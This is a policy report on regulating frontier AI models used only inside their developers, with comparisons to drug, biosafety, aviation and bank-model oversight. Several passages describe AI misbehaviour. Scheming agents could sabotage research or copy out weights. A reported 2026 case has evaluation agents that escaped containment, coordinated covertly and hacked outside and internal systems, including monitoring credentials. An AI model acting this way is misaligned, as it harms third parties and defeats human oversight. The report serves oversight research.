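# Oversight of powerful AI models used only inside the companies that build them

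## What it means to run a frontier model only inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They usually use a new model for their own programming and research before anyone outside can use it, and some models never leave the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch, and that Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in use six weeks before announcing it. The paper's only figure for GPT-5 is the three weeks for which an outside tester had the model, so OpenAI may have had it for longer.

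*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the usual definition of internal deployment: a system is performing tasks and producing value, but only within the organisation that created it. This stage follows development, when engineers are still building the system and nobody yet relies on it. It may be followed by release, which means making the model available to anyone outside the developer, whether the whole public or a few chosen partners. The paper also compares rules in the European Union and the United States, and finds that the AI laws of 2025 concentrate on systems that outside customers use.

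Internal deployment has no clear boundary with development or with public release. Engineers keep retraining a model that their colleagues already use, so there may be no date on which development stopped. A model under test does no useful work for the company, but it may have tools and permissions that let it do damage. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the usual definition is too narrow. They count any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. Delaney and colleagues' definition falls between the two, covering unreleased models and released models that run inside the company with greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters.

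The narrow definition covers only models that companies have never released to the public. It is a natural starting point, but an auditor who used it alone would miss a company that sells a filtered version of a model while using the unfiltered version to work on its own training code.

### Training compute and inference compute

A developer uses computation on a model at two stages. Training compute is the total used to build the model, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Over weeks or months, computers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, also called parameters) to improve its output. Inference compute is the amount used to run the finished model on a task. Language models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average a little less than a word, and each token they write requires another round of arithmetic with the weights.

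As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training text, and generating text takes about two per parameter for each token written. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to train. It would need about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token and about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a short answer of 1,000 tokens.

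There are three main ways to spend more than that on a task.

- **Longer reasoning.** The model writes out intermediate steps, tries an approach, checks it and goes back if it fails, all before giving an answer. If this takes 100,000 tokens, the invented model uses a hundred times the computation of the short answer.
- **Many attempts.** The developer runs the same task again and again and keeps the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will solve it at least once in 100 attempts with a probability of about 63%, and in 500 attempts with a probability above 99%. The method needs a reliable way to recognise a success, such as a test that a program must pass. It does nothing for a problem on which the model's chance is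 zero.
- **Teams of agents.** An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools: it issues a command, reads the result and decides on the next step. Many agents can divide a large task, check one another's work and pass on what they find.

Suppose a thousand agents running the hypothetical model each write ten million tokens. Together they use 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is ten million times as much as the short answer but only one six-thousandth of the training compute. A rule based only on training compute would apply in the same way to both uses.

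The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling up inference as widespread among developers, and Charnock and colleagues argue that it can raise a model's effective ability far beyond what its training compute would suggest. The developer is the user best placed to do this, because customers face prices and usage limits, while a company with its own chips sets its own inference budget, the limit on how much computation a model may use on one task. An outsider can therefore be wrong about an internal model by not knowing that it exists or by not knowing how much computation it uses.

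### How internal use differs from use by customers

Kwon and Casper compare the two settings on six points.

| | Use by customers | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage rules | Fewer safeguards; sometimes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request |
| Access | Metered and logged, through a fixed interface | Staff can change the model's instructions, behaviour and tools; models can call on other models |
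| Work | Customers' tasks, at arm's length from company systems | AI research, company strategy, analysis of detailed user data |
| Visibility | User reports, independent research, press coverage, rivals' scrutiny | Whatever the company chooses to disclose |
| Boundaries | Distinct versions that customers need to stay stable | Continual retraining and connection to other systems |
| Accountability | Public criticism, which often brings a fix | No outside pressure |

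Companies have ordinary reasons to weaken a model's safeguards for internal use. Researchers cannot easily test what a model knows about pathogens if it refuses to discuss them, and a company knows its employees better than its customers. The model's permissions matter more than its weaker safeguards. Unlike a public chatbot, which cannot run code on its maker's servers, an internal research agent may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start a training run. Permission to start a training run lets it affect what later models are like.

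Customers also help the developer by trying a model on tasks that no test team thought of and by complaining in public when it misbehaves. A model that only staff use gets no such outside testing or public criticism, and a regulator has no independent way to learn what the model can do or even that it is running.

The comparison describes what internal use allows, and a given company may not do all of it. Kwon and Casper qualify many of their entries with "often" or "can", and a developer can log every internal session and tightly restrict its own agents. An overseer should read the table as a list of things to ask about.

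### Routes to harm before release

Developers have traditionally tested AI models for safety just before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, criticized this practice in January 2025. Its paper *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. Cars and toys mainly endanger the buyer, so testing them before sale makes sense. METR named three ways an AI model could cause harm before release, all of which a test just before release would come too late to address: theft of the model, misuse by staff, and an agent that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

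Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, added larger-scale scenarios in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). In one, a scheming model, one that conceals its real aims, takes part in AI research. In another, runaway progress goes unnoticed outside the company. In a third, a single firm gathers power that nobody can check.

METR was concerned that an agent acting against its operators could sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or recruit people to help it, and that some of this could begin during training. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of research may be difficult to detect. A model that helps produce training data or grade other models could corrupt the next generation, and the damage could build over several generations before anyone noticed.

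There is a documented case of this route, though it is cruder than the scenarios. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model, by running them as agents in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to the internal-only model. An outside inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents had coordinated for days on an unauthorised message board. According to the summary in Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), about 1,200 agents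 collaborated there and about 700 joined the attack.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using the message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has since conceded that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the agents were trying to complete the evaluation, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

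This episode matches nearly every row of Kwon and Casper's table. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. It concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its customer products would have detected the activity as unsafe. No customer was involved, and the activity harmed other companies.

The case also complicates METR's advice to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before internal use becomes widespread. OpenAI was running such a test on models that were, strictly speaking, still in development, and the test itself caused the breach. Early testing therefore needs containment and monitoring as strong as those for real use, perhaps stronger, since the tester has deliberately removed some of the safeguards. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during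 testing before release. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and then withheld the details from the state, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. No court has ruled on those claims yet.

**Misuse by staff.** An employee with a helpful-only model has a tool that no customer can buy. Delaney and colleagues list weapons development and large-scale cyberattacks among the possible results, and add that an insider may be working with a foreign government or criminal group. METR also raised the political objection that society probably does not want a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. Testing cannot prevent any of this if it starts only after staff have the model.

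Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards and train out its remaining caution. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, consider unreleased models prime targets, including for states, because their abilities may be well ahead of anything on the market. METR pointed out that this risk is unusually hard to undo. A company can quickly stop using a model, but the weights can be stolen as long as they exist. However, Delaney and colleagues note that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. The risk of theft is therefore a reason for strong security from the moment training produces something worth stealing, but not much of a reason to release a model rather than keep it internal.

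Developers use their models to speed up research on better models, and outsiders cannot see that work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a very active role in designing its successor, and OpenAI's Sam Altman set March 2028 as the target for a true automated AI researcher. Kwon and Casper argue that because internal use comes before release, choices nobody outside can examine determine which products exist a year later and how soon they arrive. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would help their competitors too. The gap between internal and public models would then widen, and faster automated research would leave human reviewers less time to catch mistakes.

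A result in pure mathematics gave outsiders an unusual view of that gap. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. Much of what mathematicians would like to know about prime numbers depends on it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

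On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The model was an unreleased research version, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check on all 175,187 files and found no errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

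The model deserves only part of the credit, because the work took months of repeated attempts under expert guidance, according to press coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The proof shows what a strong unreleased model can do with a specialist and a great deal of patience. A frontier developer has that combination available, but somebody testing the public version of Claude for an afternoon had little chance of discovering what it could achieve. Alpöge also wrote that the timing of his announcement was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership, so outsiders learned of the result on a timetable set at least partly inside the company. The delay did no harm in the case of a theorem, but the same delay over a new cyberattack ability would leave everyone else undefended for as long as it lasted.

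If AI can do the work of skilled staff, a company with a much stronger private model has something like a large hidden workforce. Apollo Research worries that such a company could build up economic and political power without the public or the state noticing in time to respond. This is the most speculative of the five routes because it needs a lead that is large, lasting and well hidden, and competition makes each of these harder to achieve. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, which would make dominance by either company less likely. That does little to help the public, which can't examine either company's unreleased models.

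### What keeping a model inside does prevent

Keeping a model inside the company is an important safeguard because far fewer people who might misuse it can reach it. A company can vet its employees, log what they do and withdraw their access at once, but it has much less control over millions of outside users, some of whom will try to get around its filters. METR argued that testing before release is insufficient but still probably necessary, since it can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. It also acknowledged that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview because it thought the model's hacking skills were too dangerous to make widely available.

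How much this matters depends on the danger. If the main risk is that a model could teach an amateur to build a weapon, keeping it internal cuts off most of the people who might ask. But that doesn't reduce the risk from an agent with permission to change training code, which doesn't depend on outside users. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some people at both companies now favour keeping future frontier models internal permanently, in which case there would be no later test at release to catch what the company had missed.

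## How other industries control a product before it is sold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, and people who want stricter rules for AI often cite it as the example to follow. This kind of pre-market authorisation would not cover an AI model that never leaves its developer. But the FDA also supervises drugs long before they go on sale, and other regulators have powers over laboratory microbes, prototype aircraft and banks' private risk models. These earlier controls are a better precedent for internal deployment than pre-market authorisation.

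### Drug trials

The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Investigational New Drug Application*, require a company to file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA before it tests an unapproved drug on people. Tests on cells or laboratory animals do not need an IND. A trial of a drug already on the market can also go ahead without one if it meets certain conditions, including that it does not use a dose, route of administration or patient group that significantly raises the risk.

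The application contains a plan for the coming year, a protocol for each study, a description of how the company makes the drug, and the animal and laboratory results from which it concluded that the trial would be reasonably safe. It must also name the people who reached that conclusion and give their qualifications. First trials usually involve 20 to 80 people, and their protocols can be short except on matters critical to safety, such as monitoring vital signs. A separate ethics committee, the institutional review board, must approve every study.

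The FDA then has 30 days to object. If it does not, the trial may begin without formal approval. To stop a trial, the FDA orders a clinical hold, by telephone if necessary, and explains its reasons in writing within 30 days. The grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk to the subjects, unqualified researchers, and an application with too little information to judge the risk. A company that leaves gaps in its safety evidence may therefore have to wait until it fills them. Once a hold is in place, the company cannot proceed until the FDA tells it that it may.

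A company testing a drug must amend its filing before it raises the dose, lengthens the exposure or significantly increases the number of subjects beyond what the protocol allows. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a dose is inference compute. Under an equivalent rule, a developer that had tested a model at 100,000 tokens per task would have to file again before running a thousand copies with ten million tokens each, even if the weights had not changed.

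A drug company must report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused within 15 calendar days of determining that the event qualifies. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the company has seven days from when it first receives the information. The different starting points would have mattered in OpenAI's case, where staff saw the first signs about a month before the monitoring alert. A seven-day period counted from that first sighting would have ended about three weeks before the alert, while one counted from the company's decision that the event was reportable might never have started.

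Two other features of the reporting rules would suit AI. Companies must report a laboratory finding that suggests a significant risk to people, even if nobody has been harmed. The AI equivalent would be a worrying test result on an internal model. A report also does not count as an admission that the drug caused the event, so companies have less reason to keep quiet while they investigate.

### Microbes that stay in the laboratory

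The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning any work with them behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. It applies equally to a university growing a modified virus for research and a company that plans to sell one. It mostly excludes organisms already lawfully on the market, because their risks have been assessed under other rules. By contrast, some AI laws apply only once a model is released.

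The user assesses the risk and assigns the work to one of four classes, each with its own level of containment. If there is doubt between two classes, the stricter measures apply unless the authority agrees that the evidence supports something lighter. The class then determines how much permission the user needs:

- **Class 1, no or negligible risk.** The laboratory notifies the authority before it uses the premises for the first time. Later work in this class needs no further notice, but the laboratory must keep its risk assessments for the authority to see.
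- **Class 2, low risk.** The laboratory notifies the authority of the work. It can start at once if the premises already have clearance for this class or a higher one. Otherwise it waits 45 days and may then begin, unless the authority has objected.
- **Classes 3 and 4, moderate and high risk.** Work cannot start without written consent. The authority has 45 days to decide if the premises already have consent for work of at least the same class, and 90 days if they do not. The clock stops while it waits for more information or consults the public.

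The authority can reject the user's classification. It checks the assessment, containment, waste management and emergency plans, and can demand changes, set a time limit or suspend the work. If new information or a change in the work could significantly alter the risk, the user must tell the authority as soon as possible.

The directive defines an "accident" as a significant and unintended release that could present an immediate or delayed hazard. The user must report it immediately, even if nobody has fallen ill, and describe the circumstances, the organisms and quantities involved, and the measures taken. By this standard, OpenAI's agents caused a reportable accident when they got out of their test environment, before they accessed anything belonging to Hugging Face.

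The directive also limits secrecy in a way that AI companies might accept. A user can ask the authority to keep commercially sensitive details confidential, but the authority can never withhold the general characteristics of the organism, the place of use, the risk class, the containment measures or the evaluation of foreseeable effects. A similar rule for AI could reveal that a company is running a high-risk internal model, and what controls it uses, without exposing the model's weights or training methods.

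Biosafety rules for laboratories are the closest of the four regimes to oversight of internal deployment, but the comparison is imperfect. Microbiologists broadly know what a biosafety level 3 laboratory needs. AI agents, unlike viruses, can search for flaws in the software that contains them, so an evaluator would have to test the containment against the specific model inside it, and again when a stronger model arrived.

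### Aircraft that have not earned approval

An aircraft maker cannot show that a new design is safe without flying it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore issues experimental certificates for aircraft that lack normal approval. The Code of Federal Regulations, *Airworthiness Certificates*, lists research and development, flights to show compliance with the regulations, and crew training among the permitted purposes.

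The application is much shorter than an IND. The maker states the purpose of the experiment, the expected number of flights or length of time, and the areas where the aircraft will fly, and supplies drawings or photographs of it. After inspecting the aircraft, the FAA can ask for anything else it finds necessary to protect the public. A research certificate lasts three years unless the FAA sets a shorter period, and the maker can renew it.

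The light paperwork makes sense because the FAA mainly restricts where the aircraft can fly, so that few people are under it if it fails. The Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight test areas*, allows flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. A companion rule, quoted in a letter from the FAA, keeps experimental aircraft away from densely populated areas and congested airways unless the agency authorises an exception. According to Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a guide for pilots, night flying also needs specific authorisation, and the aircraft must carry the word "EXPERIMENTAL" where people board or sit.

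The limits loosen as evidence accumulates. A manufacturer that wants to use an experimental aircraft for sales demonstrations must normally have flown it for at least 50 hours, or five if it is an altered version of an approved type. An AI developer could similarly let a new model work only on copies of code that nothing else depends on, then give it access to live systems after a set number of logged hours without a serious problem.

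Operators report to a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and does not certify aircraft. They must notify it immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if everyone lands unhurt. They must also file a written report within ten days of an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, also requires them to preserve the wreckage and all recordings. The equivalent evidence for an AI incident would be the agents' logs, the exact version of the weights and the messages between staff who saw the first signs.

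### Risk models that no customer uses

Banks must hold capital, money of their own that can absorb losses. A bank can calculate how much it needs for its trading business with a standard formula, or ask to use its own statistical model. Such a model never leaves the bank. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards that national supervisors put into effect, still requires explicit approval before a bank relies on one.

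Before approving a bank's model, the supervisor must be satisfied that the bank's risk management is sound, that it has enough skilled staff and that the model has a record of reasonable accuracy. The supervisor may also insist on a period of live testing. Inside the bank, a unit separate from the model's designers must validate the model at least once a year. The bank needs fresh approval before making any significant change, and it must give the supervisor and its outside auditors access to the model's specifications and parameters on request. It seeks approval for each trading desk separately, but it cannot leave a desk out just because the standard formula would let it hold less capital there. A rule for AI would similarly need to prevent companies from submitting only their least risky models.

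The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* describes how a bank's risk model is checked continuously after approval. Every day the model produces a figure that the bank's trading loss should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A day counts as an exception if the loss is larger than that figure or if the bank cannot produce the numbers. Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and place the model in a green, amber or red zone.

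An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average, but chance will raise the count for some accurate models and lower it for some bad ones. If each day is independent and has probability *p* of an exception, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ. The last two columns below apply this formula to an accurate model (*p* = 0.01) and to one that produces exceptions twice as often as it should (*p* = 0.02), in that order.

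| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier used in setting capital | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

A red result almost certainly means something is wrong, and the supervisor will automatically raise the capital requirement or may withdraw permission to use the model. A green result is much less conclusive, since the faulty model would get one almost half the time. Supervisors respond to an amber result with a graded increase in the capital requirement, because an accurate model can also get that result.

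A bank that loses permission to use its own model can keep trading under the standard formula, so its supervisor can reject the model without closing the business. An AI company could similarly return to its previous model. A regulator would find it easier to suspend a new model if the company had kept the old one ready to use.

### The four regimes side by side

| | Drug trials (US) | Modified microbes (EU) | Experimental aircraft (US) | Banks' risk models (Basel) |
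|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Giving the drug to a person | Working with the organism | Flying the aircraft | Using the model to set capital |
| **Who authorises** | FDA, by not objecting, plus an ethics committee | National authority; written consent for classes 3 and 4 | FAA | The bank's supervisor |
| **What the company files** | Plan, protocols, manufacturing details, animal and laboratory data | Risk assessment as part of a notification that varies by class | Purpose, number of flights or duration, area, drawings or photographs | Evidence on systems, staff and accuracy; a year of test results |
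| **Waiting time** | 30 days | None to 90 days, depending on class and premises | No fixed period | No fixed period; live testing possible |
| **Incidents** | 7 or 15 days | Immediately | Immediately; written report within 10 days of an accident | No incident deadline; the bank documents every exception |
| **Who may inspect** | FDA, including copying records | National authority | FAA | Supervisor and outside auditors |
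| **Who can stop the work** | FDA; the company must itself stop within 5 working days of finding an unreasonable risk | National authority | FAA, by suspending or revoking the certificate | Supervisor, by disallowing the model |

### Whether the duty follows the hazard or the sale

All of these duties can apply before a product is sold. The EU directive is tied most closely to the hazard, because its requirements depend on what the organism could do and how well the laboratory contains it. The aircraft rules apply once an aircraft takes off and could fall on someone. Drug law is tied to both marketing and hazard. An IND exempts a drug from the approval it would otherwise need before going on the market, but the duty to file one starts with the first human dose.

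A bank can build and run any risk model it likes, but supervisors step in when it wants to rely on the results to decide how much capital to hold. The distinction between running a model and relying on it also applies well to AI. Other people and systems depend on a new AI model being right when it reviews the company's code or grades the training of its successor, but not while three researchers are examining it on an isolated machine.

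Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it manufactures a new chemical. Section 5(h)(3) exempts small quantities made solely for research, including research to develop a product, as long as the company warns those doing the work of any health risk it has reason to suspect. Under the agency's rules, a "small" quantity can be as much as the research reasonably requires, with no fixed weight limit.

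An exemption like that would free almost every internal AI model from oversight, since a developer can fairly describe most of what it does with them as research. The reasoning behind it also fails for software. A few grams of a new solvent can poison only a limited number of people, but there is no equivalent small quantity of a model. The company can quickly run a thousand copies, and a thief needs to steal only one. Kwon and Casper found broad research exemptions with unclear limits in AI rules too.

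The exemptions in the drug rules and the EU directive are a better pattern because they depend on facts an inspector can check. Work on cells and animals does not require an investigational new drug (IND) application because no human subject receives the drug, and the directive exempts types of organism that meet set safety criteria. A similar AI rule would exempt a model with no network connection and no permission to change anything outside its test environment, whatever the company called the project. The exemption would end if either condition changed.

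### What AI evaluators lack

**Agreed endpoints.** An endpoint is the outcome that a drug trial measures, such as death or a heart attack. Before the largest trials begin, the company and the FDA can meet to agree on the study's design. If the trial is run as agreed, the agency will normally presume that it is good enough for a decision on approval. Bank supervisors have an even simpler measure, the bank's daily losses. AI has no equivalent for the dangers that matter most. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with set safeguards while AI developers each write their own.

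Counting incidents is not enough to measure the risk if incidents are rare. Suppose that an internal model has a 1.2% chance each day of causing a serious breach, or about three breaches in 250 days. The chance of getting through those 250 days without one is 0.988²⁵⁰, which is about 5%. After 250 days without a breach, evaluators could therefore rule out a much higher risk with reasonable confidence, but they could not tell whether breaches happen once every few years or never. They also would not know about any breaches that the monitoring had missed. Evaluators need to count warning signs as well, such as attempts to get around a restriction, because these happen often enough to measure.

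**Changing products.** Kwon and Casper argue that conventional regulation assumes a product with fixed boundaries, which an internal AI system lacks. No single checkpoint, whether a filter, a review of outputs or a periodic audit, captures the combined risk. That is a serious difficulty, but the older regimes also allow products to change. The FDA expects companies to alter how they make a drug as trials proceed, and bank supervisors expect models to change. These regulators have a working idea of which changes are large enough to report, while AI evaluators have not yet agreed on one.

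An AI regulator that copied other industries' waiting periods would often reach a decision about a model that the company had already replaced. A single backtest of a bank's risk model takes a year. The EU allows 90 days for a high-risk application from a new laboratory, about twice as long as Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. It would help to follow the EU directive's approach by approving the premises once and then each new model more quickly.

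Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit information before and during their trials. Regulators therefore see the riskiest phase while it is happening. The regulator of a frontier developer cannot do this unless a law or the company gives it access.

Agreed endpoints are the hardest of these to supply. A regulator can hire inspectors and set deadlines, but legislation cannot produce a reliable measure of whether a model would sabotage research. Until such a measure exists, oversight will have to rely more on containment and limited permissions, as it does with experimental aircraft, and less on proof that the model is safe.

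### The argument over an FDA for AI

The idea of FDA-style regulation for AI entered mainstream debate in 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked Congress for an FDA-like system for large-scale deployment, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for regulation at the same hearing. That December, *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons from the FDA for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build many products. Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, also called for FDA-style approval in October 2026.

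The strongest argument for review before sale is that it makes the manufacturer show that its product is safe, a point made in the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?*. Regulators who act only after harm have to find the victims and establish the cause, often too late to put things right. Placing the burden of proof on the developer matters even more for an internal model, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The institute, a US research group that is often critical of the AI industry, also likes the FDA's flexible endpoints, which let the agency adjust the standard of proof to the use.

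In a summary of expert discussions, the AI Now Institute (2024) expressed doubts about copying the FDA's approach in full. It concluded that the approach suits particular applications best, because an evaluator can check, for example, whether a tool for reading X-rays reads them correctly. A foundation model has too many possible uses for anyone to list its potential harms in advance. For foundation models, the institute suggested that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide.

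This objection is weaker against oversight of internal use than against approval for sale. A developer knows which of its own systems a model can reach and what work it has been given, but cannot foresee what a hundred million customers will ask for. The list of harms to check is also shorter: theft, sabotage, escape and misuse by staff. A regulator could ask for evidence on each without trying to certify that the model is safe for every purpose.

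The usual complaint about the FDA is that it is too slow. Officials take the blame if a dangerous drug gets through, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely make the news, and critics argue that this makes officials too cautious. Delay would have drawbacks in AI as well. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help a company repair them, and a developer that waits for permission may fall behind a foreign rival that does not have to. The FDA's investigational new drug (IND) process offers a possible compromise, because a company may begin human trials 30 days after filing unless the agency objects. But such a deadline protects the public only if the regulator has staff who can find the problems in a technical filing within a month.

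Opponents also fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Licensing costs a large developer little and may keep smaller competitors out, so established companies have a reason to support it. Industry leaders were among those calling for stronger standards in 2023, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Expertise is another problem, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A regulator would have to hire from those companies or rely on what they tell it.

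In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Ben Lorica, a technology writer who is generally cautious about new regulation, raised a version of this worry about a proposal to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors. He thought the proposal more practical, at least in principle, than a ban on self-improving AI, but he asked who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. The older regimes have workable answers to the second question. A European laboratory classifies its own work, and an authority can overrule it. A bank must have its models validated by staff who did not build them, and then convince a supervisor. The first question is harder to answer because of the missing endpoints.

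American proposals in 2026 have moved away from the FDA model and towards financial regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that industry and government might converge on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Such a body could attract experts by paying industry salaries, and it could reduce delay by writing rules quickly. But the risk of capture would be greater, because the firms it oversees would fund it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing the goodwill of even one could hurt the regulator.

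*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would keep the state in charge by having federal agencies and national laboratories set AI hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and higher levels would require stronger safeguards, as in microbiology laboratories. Independent examiners would supervise the companies continuously from inside, as they do at the largest banks. Unlike approval before sale, this system could cover a model that the company never intends to release. Examiners who spend years in one company may adopt its views, so the proposal would need a way to rotate them or check their work.

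The US government has so far chosen lighter oversight than formal licensing. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, ruled out licensing in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Later that month, the administration was close to completing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, as Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. It was still unclear which models would count as frontier models and how voluntary the reviews would be. The reviews were to take place before a model's public release, so a company that kept its best model for its own researchers would not have to submit it.

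## Laws and pledges that already cover internal use

The European Union and three US states regulate the internal use of frontier models. Their laws require developers to document how they manage the risk, send regular reports to an agency and notify it of serious incidents, but developers don't need permission before they start using a model internally. California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Bills in Congress would go further than any of these measures.

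### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper, relying on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, conclude that a developer takes on duties under the Act when it uses a system inside its own organisation in the EU. They acknowledge that important boundaries remain untested.

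Two research exemptions limit this. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. It would cover debugging a model, but probably not relying on it to write the company's code. Article 2(6) exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, such as a model that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the fault. Kwon and Casper argue that a model does not qualify if its purpose is to speed up work on the next commercial product.

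The Act's coverage of internal use is less certain for models than for systems. A system is a working application, and the model is the set of weights inside it. The Act's duties on large-scale risk apply to general-purpose models, which Article 2(1)(a) mentions only in connection with placing them on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper infer that the Act covers most internal models that do real work, because such models need tools and connections that turn them into systems.

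That inference may go too far, because Recital 97 also exempts a developer's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an internal research agent qualifies, and a regulator could answer that work on the next model is essential to what the company sells. Recitals guide the reading of a law but do not have the force of its articles, so only a court could settle the point.

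The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet the Act's duties on models. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. Changes in training compute, inference compute or the model's tools and permissions can require a new evaluation. A developer that let an internal model use a thousand times as many tokens on each task might therefore need a new evaluation even if the weights had not changed. None of the three state laws has an equivalent rule.

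Signatories report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Code's deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to health or property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, is five days.

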